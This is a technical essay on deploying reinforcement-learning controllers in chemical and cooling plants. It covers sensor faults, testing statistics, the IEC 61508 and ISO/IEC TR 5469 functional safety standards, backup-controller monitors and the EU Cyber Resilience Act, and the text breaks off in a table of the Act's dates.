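ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. At its Yokkaichi plant, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant warms the column, and steam supplies the rest of the heat. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to automate this with model predictive control and with rules had failed, which left manual control as the baseline.

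Yokogawa, the supplier of the plant's control system, trained a controller on a simulator of the column, using a reinforcement-learning method that needed only 30 to 40 learning cycles. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked the controller's behaviour on past operating data, including how it responded when problems occurred, and then on live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller then moved the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification.

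The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS then adopted the controller for regular use, as Yokogawa (2023) announced. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, an ENEOS manager reported more than four years of operation without problems related to the model.

Even if that means no problem of any kind, it is weak evidence against rare ones. If problems occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in four years is $e^{-4\lambda}$. This falls below 5% only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75, so with 95% confidence the record rules out only rates above about one problem every 16 months. The 35-day trial alone could rule out only rates above about one every 12 days.

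In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its learned control agents had gone into service at a major gas facility of the oil company Aramco. In November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) announced CENTUM R7.02, a version of its plant control system with "AI Control and AI Estimation".

### Energy savings are not accuracy

| | Chiller plants | Distillation column |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Up to 12 setpoints and equipment choices | Two valves |
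| Baseline | Trane's rule-based controller | Manual control |
| Duration | About three months per site, on alternate days | 35 days, then more than four years of use |
| Energy result | 9% and 13% less energy | About 40% less steam |
| Stated accuracy | Kept most limits about as often as the baseline | Level within ±5% of target |

BCOOLER and the column's controller had different baselines, so the 40% does not mean that the column's controller is three or four times as good. The evidence from the column is also weaker, because Yokogawa compares the controller's steam use with earlier use under manual control and mentions no correction for weather or production. Luo and colleagues designed their alternating days to remove such differences.

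Plant staff give the figure of ±5% in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* and say they would like to reach about ±2%. They don't say what the percentage is relative to, so if the target is a half-full column, ±5% could mean a level between 47.5 and 52.5% or between 45 and 55%. They also don't say how often the level leaves that range. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, write in *Smart control, real impact* that the controller minimised process variability, but they give no number. All batches met their specifications, which is good evidence that the level was steady enough for the product but doesn't show how much margin was left.

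A sensor error can even save energy. Chilling water less takes less energy, so BCOOLER sometimes kept the supply water as warm as the 45 °F limit allowed. If the sensor used to check this limit read 2 °F too low, the water could actually be at 47 °F, while the log would show no violation and the energy meter would show a saving. Training would then favour the error, whereas the biased thermometer in the tank had no such effect on the reward. An operator who sees savings rise for no obvious reason should therefore check the sensors.

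### Faults at the chiller plants

Luo and colleagues found missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. They recalculated the readings they could from other measurements and dropped the rest from the training data. They used the faults from the first plant as a checklist for the second, where the work went much faster.

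Miscalibration was harder to see. Each chiller has a sensor that measures the temperature of its outgoing water, and another sensor measures the temperature in the common supply pipe. When only one chiller is running, the two should read nearly the same. In one case the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water that the common sensor measured at 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the common reading to the permitted 45 °F.

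Luo and colleagues present this as a correction of the faulty sensor, which it is if the common sensor is right. The controller could not check this, because its limit referred to the common sensor. It would have made the same adjustment if that sensor had been faulty. A calibrated third thermometer would show which sensor was right.

The equipment changed as well. Mineral deposits, dirt and corrosion make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores the efficiency at once. Engineers also changed the software that passes BCOOLER's commands to the equipment several times during the tests. After any such change, the same command has a different effect, even though every sensor works.

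Old records offered little help with unfamiliar conditions. Trane's controller follows fixed rules, so many of its commands hardly varied in the historical data, and the first networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load while ignoring the commands. Their average prediction error was low, but they were useless for choosing between commands. Luo and colleagues responded in three ways:

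- **Fewer inputs.** They kept 50 of 176 available measurements and gave different parts of the network different inputs.
- **Data from BCOOLER only.** They left out the rule-based controller's records, although these were about ten times as numerous, because BCOOLER had tried more varied commands.
- **Tests of cause and effect.** They changed one command in a record, such as a chiller's setpoint by 0.5 °F, and compared the change in predicted energy use with the change that engineers expected. The average over a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

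These tests check one-step predictions and are not closed-loop tests, but they would have caught a serious defect that the usual error measure missed. The remedy was slow because a plant that records data every five minutes produces only 288 examples a day, and very few contain a fault.

### From range checks to the old controller

A plant can put several checks between its sensors and a learned controller. The numbers below are invented for a chilled-water sensor that normally reads about 45 °F and reports every five minutes.

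| Check | Rule | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Reading between 35 and 65 °F | 45 °F sent as 7.2 °C | Bias of 2 °F |
| Rate | At most 3 °F of change between readings, and some change every hour | Sudden jump, stuck sensor | Slow drift |
| Timestamp | Record at most 6 minutes old | Late record | Old value with a new timestamp |
| Comparison | Within 1 °F of an estimate | Bias of 2 °F | Same error in both sources |

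The simple checks come first because comparing an impossible or outdated value with anything else is pointless. The minimum change required of a reading has to suit the sensor, though, because a working thermometer with coarse steps may show the same number for an hour on a calm night.

For the comparison, the plant needs a second sensor or a calculation. If two chillers feed the common pipe with flows $F_1$ and $F_2$ at temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$, the mixture should have the temperature

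$$\hat T = \frac{F_1 T_1 + F_2 T_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

When 1,000 gallons a minute at 44 °F mix with 500 at 46 °F, the estimated temperature of the mixture is 44.7 °F. A common sensor that reads 42.7 °F differs from the estimate by 2 °F and fails the check. The check does not show which sensor is faulty, and it does not work if one technician has calibrated all three sensors against the same bad reference.

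When a reading fails, the software can substitute an earlier one, as BCOOLER's system did for short gaps, using a configurable look-back period. If the water was 1 °F below its limit at the last reading and can warm by at most 0.1 °F per minute, that reading is safe to use for ten minutes, or two missed records. After that, the controller needs an estimate like $\hat T$ or a different source of commands. The software should also mark every substituted value so that later training does not treat it as a measurement.

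Disagreement among the ten networks cannot replace these checks, because it tends to grow when the inputs look unfamiliar, and a reading held at 44 °F looks normal.

The last defence is to return to the existing controller. At the chiller plants, this happened automatically if BCOOLER violated a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find any permitted command. The researchers and Trane could also switch it off by hand. Some data faults were discovered only through close monitoring or because BCOOLER had already handed back control.

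At ENEOS, rule-based limits constrain the learned controller, and the existing alarms and interlocks stay active. Operators can stop the controller at any time, but deciding whether to do so is not always easy. During the 35-day trial, several operators phoned to ask whether they could switch it off because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An unusual command may be a good one or the result of a bad reading, and operators can't tell which from the valve movement alone.

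Whatever takes over from the learned controller also has to work. Trane's controller reads the plant's sensors too, so switching to it removes errors in the networks but not a bias in a shared sensor. At the column, returning to normal operation means that people adjust two valves every 15 minutes, and after four years of automatic control, fewer of them may have recent practice. Designing backup controllers belongs to functional safety, but a plant could at least schedule regular shifts under manual control.

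### Lost commands

Both deployments involve slow plants, where a missing record every now and then does little damage. Fast or unstable plants leave less time. Wafi (2026), in *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems*, simulated an unstable plant whose controller sends commands over an unreliable network:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + \eta_k B v_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the plant's deviation from its target, and $v_k$ is the command, rounded to one of a set of levels. The variable $\eta_k$ is 1 if the command arrives and 0 if the network loses it, in which case the plant receives no control action in that step.

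Without commands, a deviation in this plant grows by about 22% per step on average. The plant changed midway through each run, which raised the growth to about 41%. After the change, three lost commands in a row multiply a deviation by about 2.8. If the network loses 30% of commands independently, a series of at least three losses begins about 19 times in every 1,000 steps.

Wafi compared DDPG, one of the methods in the bench comparison by Agyei and colleagues, with an adaptive controller that adjusts its gain during operation. DDPG responded faster and damped oscillations better under its training conditions, but the adaptive controller was more robust at loss rates of 15%, 30% and more than 50%. The adaptive controller also tolerated far larger changes in the plant, which becomes more unstable as a parameter $\alpha$ increases. DDPG remained stable for $\alpha = 1$ and 2 but failed from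 3 upwards, while the adaptive controller remained stable up to 18.

The comparison gives the adaptive controller an unfair advantage, however, because it receives a message confirming whether each command arrived and DDPG does not. DDPG also trained only on the original plant, without lost commands. The result illustrates the risk of leaving a fault out of training, but it can't show whether reinforcement learning is generally worse at handling lost data.

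Wafi attributes the adaptive controller's success to its stability proof, but the proof covers less than the tests. For this plant, its condition on the loss rate $p$ reduces to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 - 1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the plant can amplify a deviation in one step. With $\sigma^2 \approx 2.65$ before the change and 4.33 after it, the proof allows a loss of at most about 19% and then 12%. Whatever the controller achieved at 30% is therefore a simulation result like DDPG's.

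Designers can also prepare a learned controller for lost data. Aqabakee, Behnia and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems*, add a component that learns the plant's dynamics, so that the controller can handle missing sensor readings as well as missing commands. They demonstrate it on two nonlinear systems and a power-system case. They argue that classical controllers often struggle with such losses because they depend on an accurate model, which is almost the opposite of Wafi's conclusion. A fair test would give both kinds of controller the same confirmation messages and the same exposure to losses.

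A requirement for lost data should state the longest run of consecutive losses as well as the average loss rate. Real networks often fail for several seconds at a time, and 100 losses in a row are much harder to handle than 100 scattered ones. The requirement should also specify what the actuator does while data is missing. Wafi's plant receives no action, but many industrial valves stay in their last position.

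### Drift, retesting and retraining

A sensor that drifts by 0.1 °F a month takes ten months to fail a comparison check with a threshold of 1 °F. Averages reveal the drift sooner. If single readings scatter by 0.5 °F, the average of a day's 288 readings scatters by only $0.5/\sqrt{288} \approx 0.03$ °F, provided the errors are independent. They rarely are, so the real scatter is larger, but a shift of 0.2 or 0.3 °F should still be visible within weeks. Two sensors at different places in a pipe can read differently even when both are correct, so the operator should watch for changes in their average difference since the last calibration.

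BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on the data collected so far, which let them follow slow changes but can cause trouble after a repair. Suppose the networks have learned that a chiller's sensor reads 2 °F too high, so the controller sets the chiller to 47 °F to get water at 45 °F. If a technician then recalibrates the sensor, the same setting produces water at 47 °F. After one day, the new data make up only about 3% of a month's examples, and the controller may break the limit until the networks catch up.

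Engineers should therefore retest the controller after certain events as well as on a schedule. Recalibrating a sensor, cleaning a heat exchanger, replacing a valve or changing the software between controller and plant can alter the effect of a command. The effect can also change with the season, for instance in the first summer after an autumn test. After a small change, an engineer might repeat only the tests that involve the affected sensor or actuator, but needs a reason to believe that the other results still hold.

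A retrained network needs the full set of tests again, because the earlier results describe a network that is no longer in use. Daily retraining is therefore hard to combine with a declared accuracy. A network used for one day cannot first go through 59 days of trials on the plant, and Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator in which to run the trials faster. They trained a new set of networks every day, so their savings of 9% and 13% are results for the whole procedure rather than for any one set.

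A plant that needs a declared figure can instead freeze the network, as the provider of the gas pressure controller does, and test each successor before switching to it. Keeping the old version makes the switch reversible. The staff at Yokkaichi plan to switch to the model they are developing and go back to the present one if it doesn't work.

The accounts of that controller's history are hard to reconcile. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cites the same model's continued use after plant changes during a shutdown as evidence of robustness. In a later account of the project, Yokogawa mentions a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, also after a shutdown. Both can be true if the plant changed at a later shutdown, and Chai places the change in the second year of operation. But Chai also lists zero model changes while claiming that the model "learned new process dynamics", which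 a controller with fixed parameters can't do. Donepudi and colleagues write that the controller restarted without retraining. If so, feedback from the level sensor most likely compensated for a fairly small change in the plant.

### Fault tests that the companies have not published

Almost everything known about these deployments comes from companies with an interest in them. Employees of DeepMind, Google and Trane wrote the cooling study. Yokogawa or its staff produced most of the accounts of the column, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. The cooling study is much more open about what went wrong than the accounts of the column are.

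Neither set of accounts describes a test in which engineers deliberately gave the running controller a biased, frozen or late reading, or made a valve stick. For the chiller plants, Luo and colleagues do not report how often data faults occurred, how often BCOOLER lost control, or how far the water temperature strayed when it did. They could not measure how much each remedy helped, because the tests were too short to run versions without them. Leaving out the two hours after each handover makes the energy comparison fairer, but it removes the period that would show how smoothly the old controller takes over.

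Yokogawa has not published a record of the column's level error or the limits on its valves. Its engineers examined how the controller responded to problems in past data, but the company has not described those problems or the responses. Replaying past data is also not a closed-loop test, but engineers could run one in the simulator used to train the controller. They could simulate a level sensor that reads 3% too high, or a valve that stops moving for an hour, without risk to the plant, and publish the resulting error in the true level.

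## Functional safety standards: failure rates and backup controllers

At Yokkaichi, conventional alarms and interlocks stay active alongside the learned controller. Interlocks that close a valve to prevent injury fall under functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed. The main international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. It limits how often these systems may fail dangerously, and the limits are too low for tests on a single plant to confirm.

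### Safety functions and their levels

A safety function brings a plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. For the hot-water tank, "close the steam valve when the water reaches 80 °C" is a safety function.

A safety function can fail because of a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. In a random hardware failure, a part such as a relay wears out or breaks. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but engineers know the average rate from experience with similar parts. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or procedures, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone removes the cause. For example, if a programmer types 800 °C instead of 80 °C, every copy of the program has the same defect.

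The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) lists the bands below. One column covers functions that act only when something goes wrong, and the other covers those that act often or all the time.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
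| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

If an ordinary control system does not follow the standard, its designer may not claim a rate below $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years.

According to IEC (2022), the levels cover both random and systematic failures. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures from data on the parts. For systematic failures in software, IEC 61508 mainly prescribes methods of specification, design and testing, which become stricter at higher levels.

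A trained network fits badly into this scheme. Once frozen, it gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic, and a spare copy would make the same mistakes. The usual methods for preventing systematic failures also assume a written design. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that training data take the place of a specification. An assessor can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement behind it, but cannot do this for a network's individual parameters.

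Engineers also like to check each safety measure separately, but in a network the measures interfere with one another. Training data added to reduce one risk can increase another, as when extra images of the intersection lowered TaxiNet's overall success rate. The ACAS Xu networks are a partial exception because they imitate a lookup table that gives the right advice.

### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

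If nobody can inspect the design, the obvious alternative is to run the controller for a long time and count failures. The calculation for the distillation column's four years without problems works for any clean record. If failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, $N$ hours without one give a 95% upper bound on that rate:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

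A year of operation (8,760 hours) without failure supports a claim of a failure rate of at most one per 2,920 hours, or four months. To show a rate below one failure per million hours, the controller has to run for three million hours without failure, which takes about 340 years on one unit.

The non-binding guidance in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 includes a table of the failure-free hours needed to support each SIL. For continuous operation at 95% confidence, it lists 3 million hours for SIL 1, 30 million for SIL 2, 300 million for SIL 3 and 3 billion for SIL 4. These figures correspond to the strict end of each failure-rate band. Meeting only the lenient end takes a tenth as many hours, which is still 34 years for SIL 1.

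Functions that act on demand are easier to test. The same annex lists 300 successful demands for SIL 1 and 3,000 for SIL 2. A tester can trigger a shut-off valve 3,000 times in a few weeks, but the tests count only if the triggers resemble real emergencies.

Any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the earlier evidence. BCOOLER's networks were replaced every day, so no single set could collect more than 24 hours on one plant. The lowest failure rate that 24 failure-free hours could demonstrate is $3/24$ per hour, or one failure in eight hours.

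### The case against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this reasoning to aircraft computers. They assumed a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, or an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten computers.

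Finding and fixing errors during the test still takes too long to reach the required failure rate. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs in which each repair lowered the failure rate, and assumed that the trend would continue. On that assumption, one program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent errors show up early, so the remaining ones get harder to find.

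Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They calculated what an observer with no earlier opinion about a program should believe after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failure. The probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Testers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

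Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the assumption of a constant failure rate. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fails on 29 February 2020. The formula would have put its failure rate at no more than one in 16 months, which would not have helped anyone relying on the program that day.

Littlewood and Strigini, like Butler and Finelli, attribute the randomness of software failures to the inputs. An input that makes a program fail will do so every time, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. This describes reasonably well a pressure controller that faces changing weather and demand, as long as future conditions resemble past ones. It does not fit a calendar error or a valve that gets slower every year.

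### Fleets, rare events and prior evidence

Running many units at once would shorten the 340 years of testing. A thousand identical carts in different warehouses collect three million hours in about four months, and they meet a greater variety of floors, loads and lighting than one cart would. But Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for an hour each do not show that any copy will run for two. Likewise, four months of testing a thousand new carts cannot show what happens when a distance sensor is five years old.

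Tests can also concentrate on the rare events that matter. Suppose a learned braking controller can cause harm only when a person steps in front of the cart, and this happens once in 1,000 hours of driving. If the controller handles 3,000 simulated cases without a failure, the probability of failure per case is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The rate of dangerous failures is then below

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000\text{ hours}} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}\text{ per hour}.$$

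The tester has replaced three million hours of driving with 3,000 short simulations. The result holds only if no other situation is dangerous, the simulator is realistic, and the cases are drawn at random from those the cart will meet. Cases picked by a search for failures, like those for TaxiNet, are not random draws. The tester also needs evidence that the dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 hours.

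Butler and Finelli accept that fast tests can work for systems that make decisions infrequently. A program that makes one decision a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing for their $10^{-9}$ target. A flight controller makes ten or more decisions a second, so they don't think its tests can be sped up this way. Some learned controllers are closer to the slow case. BCOOLER, for example, made a decision every five minutes, but simulating the effects of a decision on a whole cooling plant takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

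A developer may also cite prior evidence, such as a good record, a simple design or a proof. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this should count but show that it usually adds little. If a method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far above one in a million.

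A proof is stronger evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it applies to a description of the product and its surroundings. Similarly, the ACAS Xu proofs hold only within an assumed range of sensor readings.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that estimating software reliability numerically is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all cases. Where it is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This is compatible with the calculations above, which allow modest claims, especially for functions that act on demand, but not claims of the very low failure rates that SIL 3 and 4 require for anything that runs continuously.

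### The classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety. The examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to make automatic decisions | A network that shuts the steam valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that reports a worn safety sensor |
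| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that generates the shut-off rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A program that helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller whose errors trigger the shut-off valve |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | A forecast of the energy bill on another computer |

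A second scale classifies the technology. Class I technology, such as a simple formula whose numbers an engineer can check, can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology meets them only in part, but additional methods can close the gap. For class III, no sufficient methods are known. According to the report, deep networks are likely to fall into class II or III.

The two scales together determine what the developer must do. Existing standards are enough for class I at any level, and for all classes at level D. At levels A1 to C, class II needs additional requirements and class III has no accepted solution. Training at these levels must also end before use, which rules out controllers that learn in service, like the networks on NASA's F-15.

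A learned controller may not qualify for level D even if it has a separate shut-off valve, because it can affect how often the valve has to close. The report gives this influence as an example of level C. If the valve fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the controller lets the pressure rise too far once a year, the protection fails about once in 1,000 years. If a retrained version lets the pressure rise too far every day, the protection fails about once in three years, even though the valve is unchanged.

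For class II, the additional work begins with the data. Developers check that the test data cover every dangerous scenario they have identified, with all reasonable variations and enough examples of each. They also check that small changes to an input do not change the result. The report then describes three designs that can protect a plant from a network's errors:

- **Backup.** A monitor detects possible danger and switches to a conventional controller or a safe action, such as cutting the power.
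- **Limits.** A conventional program keeps the network's commands within a safe range.
- **Redundancy.** Several networks compute the answer, and a vote or an average decides.

The report allows developers to combine these designs or use one alone.

TR 5469 is a technical report and imposes no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to impose them. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The ISO/IEC entry for Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

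The schedule matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 refers to the new series. The draft scope of its Part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, includes class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, class II, but not class III. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the date voting on Part 1 closed and still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the edition. If TS 22440 comes later, the edition will refer makers of class II controllers to unfinished requirements.

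### How a backup controller takes over

Control engineers often call the backup design Simplex. It is meant to let them use a learned controller without relying on it for safety. The design depends on the recoverable set, which is all the plant states from which the backup can still prevent harm. For example, a cart moving slowly 10 m from a wall is in this set, but a fast cart 1 m away is already outside it before it hits the wall, because the backup can't stop it in time.

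The loop works like this:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and computes a command.
2. The monitor, a separate and simpler program, calculates where the plant could be by the time the backup takes effect. It assumes the worst command that the learned controller can give in the meantime.
3. If all these states are in the recoverable set, the learned controller keeps control.
4. If any of them is outside, the monitor switches to the backup, which brings the plant to a safe state.
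5. The learned controller gets control back only when the plant is well inside the recoverable set.

The safety argument then depends on a correct monitor, a working backup, sound sensors and a valid model of the plant, but not on the network.

For example, a factory cart approaches a wall at speed $v$, and its backup controller does nothing except brake at 2 m/s². The braking distance is $v^2/(2 \times 2)$, or 4 m from a speed of 4 m/s. The monitor has to act earlier than that. It checks the cart every 0.1 seconds, and the brake takes another 0.2 seconds to respond, so up to 0.3 seconds can pass. During this time the learned controller may accelerate the cart at up to 1 m/s². The cart then covers $0.3v + 0.045$ metres and reaches a speed of $v + 0.3$, so the monitor must switch at a distance of

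$$d = 0.3v + 0.045 + \frac{(v + 0.3)^2}{4}.$$

| Speed | Braking distance alone | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.77 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.97 m |
| 4 m/s | 4.00 m | 5.87 m |

If the monitor waits to switch until the cart is 4 m from the wall, which is the braking distance, it switches too late, and in the worst case the cart hits the wall at 2.7 m/s. No later decision can correct this, since the backup is already braking as hard as it can. TR 5469 likewise states that a monitor for a moving system has to switch while a safe state is still reachable, given the system's inertia.

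The calculation also depends on how hard the cart can brake. If a wet floor reduces braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², a cart that switches at 5.87 m can still hit the wall at about 2.2 m/s. The monitor therefore has to use the weakest braking the cart's owner expects, which makes it switch earlier even when the floor is dry.

The cart is safe once it stands still, but an aircraft in the air has no equivalent safe state, so its backup controller has to keep it flying. Engineers must therefore work out the recoverable set, which is all the speeds and attitudes from which the backup can do so.

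### What the protection costs

Suppose the wall is a loading ramp, and the learned controller correctly brakes at a gentle 1 m/s² to stop exactly at the ramp's edge. When the cart has slowed to 1.9 m/s, 1.9 m from the ramp, the monitor calculates that a sudden acceleration would be dangerous and switches to the backup, which stops the cart about 0.7 m short. To get within 10 cm of the ramp without triggering the monitor, the cart would have to move at less than 7 cm/s.

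TR 5469 warns of this effect in designs with limits. If the limits are too simple, the network imitates the limiter and brings no benefit. A better limit can help, for example when a separate circuit prevents the cart from speeding up near the ramp. The monitor then no longer has to allow for acceleration, and the cart can continue the same gentle approach until 0.7 m before the ramp.

Frequent switching also wastes time. An unnecessary stop from 4 m/s takes two seconds of braking and four seconds of acceleration at 1 m/s². The cart covers 12 m in those six seconds, which would have taken three seconds at full speed, so each stop loses three seconds. Twenty such stops an hour lose one minute, and 200 lose ten. If the monitor returns control to the learned controller at the same distance at which it takes control away, the cart can switch back and forth many times in a row, so the monitor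 should wait until the plant is well inside the recoverable set.

A test of the design therefore has to report the number of switches, the failures after a switch and the lost output separately. The chiller plants had an automatic return to the old controller, but outsiders can't judge it this way without a count of the takeovers. Even a count can mislead if it doesn't separate real emergencies from easier cases. Suppose a cart runs for 1,000 hours with 500 switches and no collision. If all 500 were real emergencies, the backup's failure rate in emergencies is at most about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If 490 were gentle approaches to a ramp, only ten were emergencies, and the upper bound rises to 26%. The other 490 did test the switch and the brake, but under easier conditions.

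### One fault that defeats both controllers

A backup helps most when it fails independently of the controller it protects. Suppose the learned controller causes a dangerous situation once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail in 1 of 100 such situations. If the failures are independent, harm occurs at a rate of

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-7}\text{ per hour}.$$

Suppose a tenth of the dangerous situations come from a faulty distance sensor that the monitor also uses. The backup never takes over in those cases, so they contribute $10^{-6}$ per hour. The total is about eleven times the first figure, although the learned controller is no worse. Safety engineers call such a fault a common cause.

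On the cart, a sensor that reads 1 m too far delays the switch by 1 m, and the cart can hit the wall at 2 m/s. If the sensor's reading freezes at 10 m, the monitor may never switch. Even the best conventional backup software would not help, just as Trane's controller could not remove a bias in a sensor it shared with BCOOLER.

HSE, Britain's safety regulator, recommends guarding against common-cause failures with different technologies, physical separation, and independent utilities and maintenance. It also prefers simple solutions to complex ones. For the cart, a pressure-sensitive bumper with its own power supply and its own connection to the brake would follow much of this advice. The bumper reacts only on contact, so it would have to be thick enough, or the cart slow enough, for the brake to stop the cart in time. The brake would remain a possible common cause of failure unless the cart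 had two.

Independence is also hard to achieve in software. Daniels and Tudor cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote programs to the same requirements. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being difficult for everyone. Networks trained on the same data are likely to have this problem at least as badly, which is why TR 5469 recommends varying the teams, training data, sensors and hardware as well as the networks. Even so, Hatton, also cited by Daniels and Tudor, found that a vote among three of the programs was five to nine times as reliable as a single one.

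A human backup can make things worse. In an example from TR 5469, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver does not see the ice, is puzzled by the low speed and takes over.

### Whether a network may perform the safety function itself

The backup design keeps the learned controller outside the safety function, where cautious engineers want to leave it. TR 5469 notes that some standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions, and it concludes that no known methods reduce the risk enough for class III. The statistical argument also supports keeping the controller outside, because a network with no checkable design must have its failure rate shown by testing, and testing cannot demonstrate the low rates that the higher safety integrity levels require.

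Some hazards have no simple detector. A pressure switch can detect dangerous pressure in a pipe, and a light barrier can detect something crossing a line, but neither can distinguish a person lying on a road from a plastic bag. If only a learned system can recognise the hazard, a conventional monitor cannot detect when to switch to the backup controller, and banning learned safety functions means either banning the vehicle or doing without the protection. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* addresses such cases for carmakers, covering safety requirements, data, architecture and testing for AI in road vehicles.

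Much therefore depends on whether a conventional device can detect the danger in time. One can for the gas pressure controller, so using a network instead would add risk without any benefit. For a cart moving among people, it may depend on speed, since the cart can rely on a bumper only when it moves slowly.

A network can also improve safety without being relied on. TR 5469 puts AI at level C if it clearly reduces risk further and its failure would not make the remaining risk unacceptable. For example, a cart could have a light barrier that meets the required SIL on its own, plus a camera network that brakes earlier when it recognises a person. The owner claims no failure rate for the network. It may still prevent injuries, but it must not be able to release the brake once the light barrier has applied it.

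## The Cyber Resilience Act and the security of industrial products

Functional safety calculations mostly concern accidental faults. An attacker can cause a fault on purpose, at the worst moment, and in a controller and its backup at the same time. Cyber-resilience is the ability to withstand an attack, keep essential functions running and recover. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) legally requires it of most connected products sold in the EU, with or without AI.

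For example, a metal press might have a learned controller that sets the pressing force for each sheet of steel. A separate light curtain, a row of light beams in front of the press, stops the machine when someone reaches in. The press has a network connection, through which its maker sends updates.

### Scope and dates

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that a company supplies commercially and that can connect to a device or network. This includes the press, and its controller if the maker sells it separately. If the neural network runs on the maker's server and the press cannot work without it, the Act covers that software too. The Act does not cover cars, medical devices, certified aviation products or identical spare parts. A factory that trains a controller only for its own plant does not supply a product, so the Act generally does not apply to it.

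| Date | What applies | To which products |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | All products in scope, including those already sold |
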